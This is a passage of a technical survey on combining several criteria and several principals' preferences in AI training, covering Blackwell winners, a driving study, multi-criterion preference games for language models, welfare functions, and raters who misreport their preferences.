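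If a mixture's win rate is the average of its parts' win rates, no single table of overall win rates can show the mixture beating both the fast policy and the comfortable one. Against the comfortable policy, the mixture would win half of 50% plus half of 40%, or 45%. In general, the mixture could beat the comfortable policy only if the fast policy did, and it could beat the fast policy only if the comfortable policy did, but the two policies can't both beat each other. Bhatia and colleagues therefore assume that win rates average this way on each criterion separately, and they combine the criteria with a nonlinear rule.

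Whether the overall win rate averages in this way depends on what people compare. If the car picked one policy at the start of each trip, every passenger would experience only that policy, and the mixture's win rate would by definition be the average of the two policies' win rates. The mixture can beat both policies only if passengers experience both on the same trip. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, the car picked a policy again every 18 time steps and most drives lasted 80 time steps, so passengers could experience both.

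A user who asks a language model one question gets only one response, just as a passenger whose car picks one policy per trip experiences only that policy during the trip. The driving example therefore supports mixing responses only if people judge a long conversation or many answers together.

### The target set and the Blackwell winner

Let π be the developer's chosen distribution over options, π′ an opponent's distribution, and P(π, π′) the list of π's win rates against π′, one for each criterion. The developer also chooses a target set S of all acceptable lists of win rates. One of Bhatia and colleagues' examples requires win rates of at least 40% on both comfort and speed. Another requires at least 30% on each and a total of at least 90%. If S contains a list, it also contains every list that is at least as high on every criterion.

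It may be impossible to stay in the target set against every opponent. The Blackwell winner is the distribution that comes closest in the worst case:

π* = argmin_π max_π′ distance(P(π, π′), S).

The formula measures how far, at most, an opponent can push each π's win rates from the target set, and selects the π for which this distance is smallest. With one criterion and a target of at least 50%, that π is the von Neumann winner.

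Weighted sums are also a special case. If the target set contains every list whose weighted average is at least 50%, the Blackwell winner is the von Neumann winner of the weighted win rates. Bhatia and colleagues prove that the converse fails, using two options, of which the first always wins on one criterion and always loses on the other. The target is at least 50% on both. If the developer picks the first option with probability p and the opponent picks it with probability q, the developer's win rates are

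½ + (p − q)/2 and ½ − (p − q)/2.

One of the two criteria falls short of the target by |p − q|/2. The opponent will choose q = 0 or q = 1, whichever is further from p, so the developer does best by choosing p = ½, which limits the shortfall to ¼. No weighted sum has this even mixture as its only optimum. If one criterion has more weight, the corresponding option scores highest, and if the weights are equal, all mixtures score the same.

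### A solution without an equilibrium

This game has the same structure as the (Im)balancing act. The developer wants p and q to be equal, and the opponent wants them to be far apart, so no pair of choices is stable. If the opponent commits first, the developer can copy the opponent's choice and meet the target exactly, but if the developer commits first, the shortfall is ¼.

The distance formula uses average win rates, so the developer has an SER objective. Ropke and colleagues show that an equilibrium exists under SER if every player's utility is continuous and quasiconcave. The developer's utility meets this condition because it is minus the distance to a convex set. The opponent's utility is the distance itself, which generally isn't quasiconcave. But when the target is a weighted average, the distance depends only on that average, so both utilities meet the condition and an equilibrium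 exists.

A Blackwell winner exists even without an equilibrium, because the developer commits first by definition. Bhatia and colleagues prove that, for a convex target set, the worst-case distance is a continuous and convex function of the developer's mixture π. A continuous function over the mixtures of finitely many options has a minimum, and convexity makes that minimum practical to compute. The developer would want to change the mixture after seeing the opponent's reply, but this doesn't matter because the opponent is only a device for finding the worst case. In the (Im)balancing act, by contrast, the two friends each have their own preferences and would keep adjusting their plans.

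David Blackwell's own solution, in 1956, was to let the game repeat. A target set is approachable if a player can bring the average payoff closer and closer to it, whatever the opponent does. Blackwell proved that a convex set is approachable exactly when the player could meet the target in any single round if they knew the opponent's strategy in advance. In the example with two options, the developer can copy the opponent's previous choice. The differences between p and q then cancel from one round to the next, and after 100 rounds both average win rates are within half a percentage point of 50%.

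The projection method described earlier for language models builds on this repeated version. Bhatia and colleagues don't use the repeated version because choosing a policy from people's comparisons is usually a single decision, with no later rounds to correct it.

### The driving study

Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated driving policies. Policy A kept to the right and drove slowly, B kept to the left and drove as fast as possible, C was cautious and avoided collisions, D was drawn towards other cars and obstacles, and E kept to the centre lane and moved ahead of other cars. Fifty people recruited online compared every pair on five criteria and overall. C won overall against each of the others, with 57% to 75% of the votes, and also won under all nine weighted sums the researchers tried.

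They fixed two target sets before collecting the data. The looser one required a win rate of at least 40% on low collision risk, 20% on quickness and 30% on each of the other criteria. The stricter one required at least 25% on every criterion, and win rates on low aggression and low collision risk that added up to at least 90%. The Blackwell winner for the looser target was a broad mixture of all five policies. For the stricter target, it was 65% policy E and 31% policy C, with small shares of the other three.

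A second group of 41 people compared these mixtures with the original policies. Against C, the mixture for the stricter target won 66% of the votes (p = 0.0298), and the mixture for the looser target won 29%.

The table compares these results with what one would predict by averaging the first group's win rates for each policy in the mixture:

| Share preferring the mixture to C | Looser target, predicted | Looser target, observed | Stricter target, predicted | Stricter target, observed |
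|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less aggressive | 44% | 22% | 45% | 66% |
| More predictable | 45% | 32% | 44% | 61% |
| Quicker | 47% | 76% | 43% | 44% |
| More conservative | 44% | 20% | 44% | 71% |
| Lower collision risk | 44% | 32% | 45% | 59% |
| Overall | 40% | 29% | 42% | 66% |

The overall result for the stricter target fits the driving example, because a mixture beat C when averaging predicted that it would lose. But the theory assumes that averaging works on each criterion, and most of the predictions for individual criteria were also far off. The successful mixture beat C outright on four of the five criteria, rather than being a compromise that lost slightly on all of them. The study therefore gives some evidence that people can prefer a mixture, but not that they do so for the reason the theory gives.

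The evidence for the preference itself is also modest. With 41 people, the 66% figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. A win by either of the two mixtures would have supported the researchers' hypothesis, and correcting for two tests would raise the p-value to about 0.06.

The published win rates help explain why the targets led to such different mixtures. Policy E on its own meets the looser target against all five policies, so it and the broad mixture are both Blackwell winners, and the definition gives no reason to choose between them. When a target is too easy, the result depends on which qualifying solution the algorithm happens to find. When people compared the two directly, 61% preferred E to the broad mixture.

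The stricter target nearly determines the answer. C alone fails because only 11% of people found it quicker than B. E alone fails because its win rates against C on low aggression and low collision risk add up to 86%. A mixture of only C and E meets the target if C's share is between about 29% and 33%.

This answer depends heavily on B, which got only 30% of the overall votes against C. If B were not on the list, C would meet the stricter target by itself and mixing would be unnecessary. The worst-case opponent can use any option on the list, including one that the developer would never deploy. The target set and the list of options therefore each hold part of the developer's utility, and in this study the researchers chose both. Bhatia and colleagues leave open whether choosing a target set can be automated.

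### Preference games in language-model training

In the driving study, people could compare every pair of policies. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the number of options, so people can't compare every pair of responses a language model might give. Developers instead use a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer, or ask another language model to judge.

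Several methods already train language models on the single-criterion game. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the approach to Dudík and colleagues. The goal is a policy that wins at least half the time against any other, even if preferences are cyclic. Since the game is symmetric, the model can play against itself. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the game to more than two players, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) mentions versions in which one player commits first.

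Practical algorithms can differ from the theory. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) re-implemented one called Direct Nash Optimization. In each round, the model writes several answers to a prompt, GPT-4o rates them along with an answer of its own, and training favours highly rated answers over poorly rated ones. After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o had risen from 31.7% to 45.3%, though GPT-4o was also the judge. In theory, the solution is a mixture of the models from every round, but the practical version keeps only one. Also, because each answer gets a single rating, the ratings always form a ranking, so they can't represent the circular preferences that were the reason for using a game.

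*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to several criteria. A judge model compares two responses on each item of a checklist written for the prompt. In their test on 100 prompts, the judge's preferences were often cyclic. For example, it could prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. Asking about each item separately made cycles less common but didn't eliminate them.

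They also limit the opponent. If the opponent could choose both the criterion and any policy at all, every model might look bad, much as B made C look bad in the driving study. Their objective is

max_π min_π′ E_x[ min_k P_k(π beats π′ | x) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) ],

where P_k is the win rate on criterion k. The KL penalty applies to the opponent and not to the model in training. Since the opponent is trying to make the total small, it pays for moving away from the reference model.

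As in the example with two options, the order of play matters, so self-play wouldn't work. But the opponent's best reply has the same formula as the best policy under a KL penalty, with each response's score replaced by minus the model's win rate against that response. Zhang and colleagues substitute this formula into the objective, which leaves a problem for one player. Their algorithm, PROSPER, samples responses from the model and the reference, finds the checklist item on which the model does worst for that prompt, and trains the model to improve on it.

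The minimum applies to win rates averaged over the model's responses to a prompt, so this is a prompt-level objective and has the weakness described earlier. Suppose the reference model always gives the same ordinary answer. A dangerous answer always beats it on helpfulness and loses on harmlessness, while a refusal does the reverse. A model that gives each of these half the time has a 50% win rate on both criteria. A model that always ties with the reference on both criteria also has 50% win rates, so the two get the same score.

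Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They compared PROSPER with a weighted sum of checklist scores and with two simpler versions of their own method. The larger model's scores on two tests of open-ended answers, with GPT-5 mini as judge, were:

| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
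| Weighted sum | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| One overall judgement, opponent adapts | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| Separate items, opponent fixed at the reference | 47.6 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

Judging the items separately added 5 points on Arena-Hard but made almost no difference on AlpacaEval. Using an adapting opponent helped on both benchmarks. PROSPER's lead over the weighted sum is harder to interpret, because the weighted-sum method scored each response on its own instead of comparing pairs. The results are good evidence for the method as a whole, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from replacing the weighted sum with the worst criterion.

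*Which Preferences to Train On* (2026) uses a different kind of opponent, which chooses how much weight users place on each criterion. The paper gives an example in which users with some weightings are hard to serve well. If these users are in the minority, training for the average user neglects them, while training for the worst case does not.

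## One model trained for several principals

The opponents in the previous section are tools for finding a model's weaknesses, so nobody's welfare depends on how well they do. But a language model also has real principals, including its users, the raters who judge its responses and the company that trains it. These principals may value the same criterion scores differently. The company trains one model whose policy affects all of them, whereas in a game each would choose their own strategy.

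### Shared payoffs and separate utilities

The 2019 survey by Rădulescu and colleagues classifies multi-objective problems with several agents by whether everyone receives the same payoff vector and by whose utility counts:

| | The group has one utility | Each agent has their own utility | An outside rule combines the agents' utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives the same vector | A football team | Friends choosing a holiday | A planner choosing a fair holiday for the friends |
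| Each agent receives a different vector | – | Commuters choosing between taxi and train | An auction designed for a fair outcome |

One cell is empty because people who receive different vectors generally end up with different utilities, even if they share a utility function.

The (Im)balancing act covers cases like the friends choosing a holiday, whereas a developer who trains one model for several principals is more like the planner. If the model drafts a public statement for an organisation, every member gets the same text and therefore the same vector of criterion scores. A chatbot's users send different prompts, so their average scores differ. According to the survey, different vectors are much harder to handle. When everyone receives the same vector, they all agree that a policy is worse than another if it scores lower on every criterion, so the planner can discard it. With different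 vectors, a policy that is bad for one person may be the best available for another. The methods in this section mostly avoid this difficulty by assuming that all principals judge the same responses to the same prompts.

Vamplew and colleagues describe how to set up such a problem in two layers. Each principal i has a utility function u_i that turns the criterion scores v into one number. A welfare function W then combines the principals' utilities into the number that training maximises:

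W(u₁(v), …, u_n(v)).

### The choice of a second rule

A single optimiser has a best policy if W and the utility functions u_i are continuous and there are finitely many possible responses, so the endless switching in the (Im)balancing act can't occur. The principals' conflict is instead over the choice of W.

Suppose a planner books the four-day trip for the two friends. As before, friend 1's utility is x² + y² and friend 2's is x · y, where x and y are the numbers of beach and museum days:

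| Trip | Friend 1 | Friend 2 | Sum | Lower of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 10 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 30 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 32 |

A planner who maximises the sum picks (4, 0), which is friend 1's favourite. One who maximises the utility of the worse-off friend picks (2, 2), which is friend 2's favourite.

These results depend on the units of utility. If we multiply friend 2's utility by ten, friend 2 still ranks every trip and every gamble over trips the same way. But the sums become 16, 40 and 48, so the planner who maximises the sum now picks (2, 2), as they would with any factor above 2. For the planner who protects the worse-off friend, the lower utilities become 0, 10 and 8, so the choice moves from (2, 2) to (3, 1). The rescaling helps friend 2 under the sum but hurts them under the other rule, because friend 2 now appears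 to be the better-off friend.

Maximising the product, known as Nash welfare, avoids this problem. Vamplew and colleagues note that its supporters like it because the scale of each person's utility makes no difference. But the zero point still matters. If we subtract 8 from friend 1's utilities, so that their worst trip scores 0, the three products become 0, 6 and 0, and the planner picks (3, 1) instead of (2, 2).

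A planner can sometimes do better for both friends than they could separately. Suppose friend 1 cares about each trip and friend 2 about the average trip. The planner can book four beach days on half of the trips and four museum days on the other half. Friend 1 then gets 16 every time, and friend 2 gets 4 from an average of (2, 2), so each gets the best possible result. In the equilibrium of their game, friend 1 got only 10, because the friends could not coordinate their choices.

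### Teachers with different priorities

*LEMUR* applies the two-layer approach to simulated robots without predefined scores or utilities. Each teacher has a profile, a list of weights on the criteria. For a running robot, one teacher put 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on saving energy, and the other did the reverse. The method learns a separate reward model from each teacher's comparisons of short clips. It then trains six policies, each with its own weights on the teachers, and lets each teacher pick the policy that suits them best.

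Both layers are weighted sums, so they combine into a single weighted sum. A policy that weights the two teachers equally in effect puts 0.5 on speed and 0.5 on energy. Whatever weights a policy puts on the teachers, its weight on speed stays between 0.4 and 0.6. The two friends' utilities can't be combined this way because they are not linear.

On the running task, each teacher's best policy achieved at least 90% of what training on the teachers' true utilities achieved, even when the profiles were as far apart as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). A single policy trained on the plain average of the two learned rewards made little progress on any of the four tasks. The researchers conclude that merging conflicting rewards into one number harms learning. But each of their six policies also maximises one number, and on the running task the plain average lies in the middle of the narrow range those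 policies cover. The difference is more likely due to the six policies sharing experience, since removing that sharing hurt performance more than any other change the researchers tested. The scoring also favours a set of policies, because it counts only the best of the six for each teacher.

The comparison with PbMORL, an earlier method that also trains six policies, is fairer. The researchers scored each method's best compromise on the running task, counting the worse-off teacher's utility twice as heavily as the other's. *LEMUR* scored 4,886 and PbMORL 3,313. Nearly all the teachers were simulated. In the one test with people, the researchers themselves acted as the teachers and gave 200 comparisons each, which took less than half an hour.

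### Protecting the worst-off group

An early attempt to do this for language models came from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. Their algorithm sorts raters into groups with similar preferences and trains a reward model r_g for each group g. It then maximises

min_g E[r_g(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Each group's reward applies to single responses, as under ESR, but the minimum is taken over the groups' average rewards, as under SER. A policy can therefore score well by pleasing one group with half of its responses and another group with the rest.

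In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the new method produced reviews that were positive and short. In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated the users. As the ratio between two groups rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's preferences fell from 70% to 42%, worse than guessing.

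Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B for three pairs of groups. All six groups preferred the new method's answers to those of a model trained on a single reward with balanced data. But the gains in win rate ranged from 0.8 to 8 percentage points on only 50 prompts, so most of these gains could be due to chance. The gains over models trained on unbalanced data were larger, but the new method had learned from equal numbers of users in each group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) later found that the method does much worse when one group supplies far less data, and proposed learning what the groups have in common to compensate.

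The method also has to identify the worst-off group, which is difficult because separately trained Bradley–Terry models have no common zero. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores wouldn't change the preferences its model predicts, but it could make the algorithm prioritize the other group.

Xiong and Singh avoid comparing groups' utilities directly. In their version, all groups agree on the criterion scores but may differ in the weights, the exponent of the power mean and the minimum value they require. Each group therefore has its own target set of acceptable averages. One of their two objectives, consensus, brings the policy as close as possible to the averages that every group accepts.

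Suppose one group requires an average helpfulness of at least 3, another requires an average harmlessness of at least 3, and the model's two averages always add up to 4. The closest the model can get to meeting both requirements is (2, 2). If the first group raises its requirement to 5, the closest point becomes (3, 1). The method works without comparing the groups' utilities, but it favors the group that demands more.

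The other objective is to minimize malfare, which combines the groups' squared distances from their own target sets. An exponent q controls how much the worst-served group counts. For example, suppose two groups have equal weight, and one policy misses their targets by 0 and 3 while another misses both by 2.2. The first policy has lower malfare when q = 1 (4.5 versus 4.84), and the second has lower malfare when q = 2 (4.84 versus 6.36). Both objectives need convex target sets, which excludes anyone with preferences like friend 1's. If friend 1 demanded a utility of at least 10, the target set would include average returns of (4, 0) and (0, 4) but not their midpoint, (2, 2).

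Xiong and Singh tested consensus in ten settings with two groups each, and it came closer to the shared target than a version of max-min training in seven of them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the groups disagreed in only five settings, and consensus did better in three of those. In the other five, which combined harmlessness with helpfulness, one group asked only that the averages not be negative, which the other group's target already required. The evidence is also weaker because the competing method applied its minimum to each response, while the test measured averages.

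### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

Economists had a similar debate decades earlier. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if two conditions hold. The preferences of the group and of each member over lotteries must follow expected utility theory, and the group must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is.

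The last condition means that the group's preferences can depend only on the members' expected utilities. Expected utility theory then requires the value of a 50/50 mixture of two lotteries to be halfway between their values. Only a linear function of the members' expected utilities meets this requirement for every mixture. Skalse and Abate note that the theorem assumes finitely many outcomes, which holds for a language model with a maximum response length.

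Under the theorem, the combined utility must be linear in the principals' utilities, but each principal's utility can be nonlinear in the criteria. A principal who values each response at the product of its helpfulness and harmlessness therefore meets the conditions. If a principal instead applies that product to the model's average scores, the resulting preferences violate the independence axiom. Harsanyi's argument thus covers principals who use ESR but not principals with nonlinear utilities who use SER.

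*The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify training a reward model on the sum of users' utilities, though it acknowledges that its utilities are for definite outcomes and Harsanyi's are for lotteries. The difference matters because preferences over lotteries are what show how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. Even with lotteries, the theorem doesn't determine how to weight one person against another, since multiplying friend 2's utility by ten still satisfies every condition. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that other ways of combining preferences may often work better in practice, even for someone who accepts Harsanyi's sum as an ideal.

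The principals must also agree on the probabilities, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out. Suppose one principal thinks there is an 80% chance of rain and another thinks there is an 80% chance it stays dry. A policy that serves the first if it rains and the second if it doesn't gives each, by their own estimate, an 80% chance of getting their way. Both prefer this policy to a coin toss, but under a fixed weighted sum with a single set of probabilities, it can at best tie with the alternatives. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) studies compromises of this kind, in which priorities shift as events unfold, and recovers Harsanyi's sum as the special case of shared beliefs.

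The economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967. Suppose two people need the same indivisible good, and whoever gets it has a utility of 1 while the other has 0. The sum is 1 whether the good goes to the first person, the second, or the winner of a coin toss. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both people a chance.

A planner can agree with Diamond by averaging each person's utility over the outcomes first and then applying a rule that favours equality. If the rule takes the lower utility, the coin toss is worth ½ and giving the good to either person outright is worth 0. If the planner applies the rule to each outcome before averaging, the coin toss is also worth 0, because somebody always ends up with nothing. Economists call these the ex ante and ex post approaches, and they correspond to SER and ESR, with people in place of criteria.

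One problem with the ex ante approach is that a planner who recalculates after each coin toss never hands over the good, because giving it to the winner is then worth 0 and tossing again is worth ½. To avoid this, the planner has to remember that the loser already had a fair chance. Harsanyi's defenders can also reply that if people care about having a fair chance, their utilities should already include it.

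Max-min training takes the ex ante approach. Someone who uses a model hundreds of times actually benefits from being favoured in half of its responses, but someone who asks a single important question gets only a chance of being favoured.

### When raters misreport

The analysis so far assumes that the planner knows everyone's utilities. A developer has to learn them from feedback, so raters do make a strategic choice when they decide what to report.

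The (Im)balancing act can arise this way. Suppose a planner asks two friends how many beach days they each want, from 0 to 4, and books the average. Each friend then controls half of the trip, as in the original game, so no pair of reports is stable if they care about their average trip.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a rater can gain by misreporting their preferences even when everyone's utility is linear. Suppose response A scores (½, ½) on two criteria and response B scores (¾, 0). Rater 1 cares only about the first criterion and rater 2 only about the second. If both are honest, A has a total utility of 1 and B has ¾, so a developer who maximises the sum picks A, and rater 1 gets ½. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second criterion as much as they like the first, A's reported total falls to ½ while B's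 stays at ¾. The developer then picks B, which gives rater 1 ¾ and rater 2 nothing.

The same lie works against a developer who protects the worse-off rater. In this example, rater 2 gives the criteria equal weight. Honest reports again lead to A, which is worth 0.5 to both. After the lie, A seems to be worth 0 to rater 1, and the developer switches to B. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider only a choice between the two responses. A developer who could also mix them would give B 57% of the time, which would still raise rater 1's true utility from 0.5 to 0.64.

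The damage can be much greater when a rater claims to care about a criterion that nobody values. Suppose ten raters each put a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, and an eleventh cares only about mentions of a certain product. An answer with a helpfulness of 10 gives the ten raters a total utility of 10. A useless answer scores 10.1 for formality and briefly mentions the product, which is worth 0.1 to the eleventh rater. If the eleventh rater claims to put a weight of 1 on formality, the useless answer wins by 10.1 to 10, although its true total utility is 0.1.

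A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, implies that when there are at least three options and people may have any preferences, a strategyproof method must follow one person, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among rules of these kinds. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this to prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible total utility. For example, nine of ten raters may love an option that the tenth ranks a close second. A method that always follows the tenth rater gets a total of about 1, when nearly 10 was possible.

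They then propose a method that is nearly strategyproof under an extra assumption. It estimates each rater's weights, takes the median weight on each criterion, and allows cautiously for errors in the estimates. The most a rater can gain by lying roughly halves when the number of comparisons quadruples.

The extra assumption is that the model can set its average score on each criterion independently of the others. The best policy then makes the score on a criterion as high as possible if the raters' median weight on it is positive, and as low as possible if it is negative. Raters in effect vote on each criterion separately, so a rater who wants a higher score on one cannot gain by claiming to want a lower one. But under this assumption the model never has to trade helpfulness against harmlessness. The assumption fails in the example with responses A and B, and whenever the averages must add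 up to a fixed total.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that the method approaches the best policy as more raters take part. This is true only if the median weight approaches the average weight, which it doesn't always do. If 60% of raters give humour a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.34 and the median is −0.1. The method would then remove as much humour as possible, even with many raters, although more humour would increase total utility.

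The median is resistant to lies because it doesn't depend on how strongly people feel. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds a similar effect in ordinary RLHF. If raters always choose the response they claim to prefer, their choices show the direction of their preferences but not the strength. In that limit, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule under which raters vote on each issue separately. When choices are partly random, as in the Bradley–Terry model, a rater can exaggerate by choosing one side more consistently than their real preferences warrant.

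Developers could also give raters a reason to be honest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes, including some that reward subjective answers nobody can check directly. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) looks for a way to weight workers over many rounds so that honesty brings them more influence or pay in the long run. Training on noisy comparisons provides neither exact statements of people's preferences nor a nearly optimal policy, and Rădulescu and colleagues warn that payment schemes typically need both.

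Bradley–Terry training resembles the Borda count, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests using voting rules that are harder to manipulate. In *The Alignment Game* (2025), two parties repeatedly select the outputs that shape a model's later behaviour, and neither can gain by misreporting its preferences. This result depends on the details of that selection process, so it may not hold for ordinary RLHF.

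### Offering a choice of policies

A developer can avoid some of these conflicts by training several policies and letting each principal choose. A coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every utility function a user might have. For the two friends, the trips (4, 0) and (2, 2) form a coverage set. If they travel separately, each can take the trip they prefer, and nobody has to compare their utilities.

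*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) calls the loss from training for the wrong objective a "capability tax". In the earlier example of two people with different weights, this tax was 1 point of utility for the first person, because an even compromise led to response B. With both policies available, that person would not lose the point.

People choosing from a fixed set for their own use also have no reason to lie, though they may have had one earlier, while their feedback was shaping the set. They may not know their utility function well enough to choose in advance. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent that watches for signs that its user is unhappy, apologises, and switches to a policy that fits its revised estimate of what the user wants.

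The set can become very large. With two criteria and weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible weightings. Vamplew and colleagues mention a psychological theory with ten basic human values, and using those as the criteria would allow 92,378 weightings with the same steps. They note that most existing algorithms are efficient only when there are few criteria.

Training one policy per weighting can also miss balanced answers that some users need. In the earlier example with answers scoring (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.9, 1.9), none of these policies would favour the balanced answer. A user who cares about average scores can mix the other two answers and get (2, 2), but a user who needs a single balanced answer won't find a policy in the set that reliably gives one.

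When the principals must share one outcome, they still have to choose one policy from the set, just as friends who travel together have to agree on a trip. Rădulescu and colleagues suggest using the coverage set as the input to a negotiation. Vamplew and colleagues also mention a vote, but principals could again misreport their preferences to influence the result. Even when each user has their own policy, the least harmless one can give answers that harm people who had no say in the choice, so safety limits still have to apply to every policy on offer.
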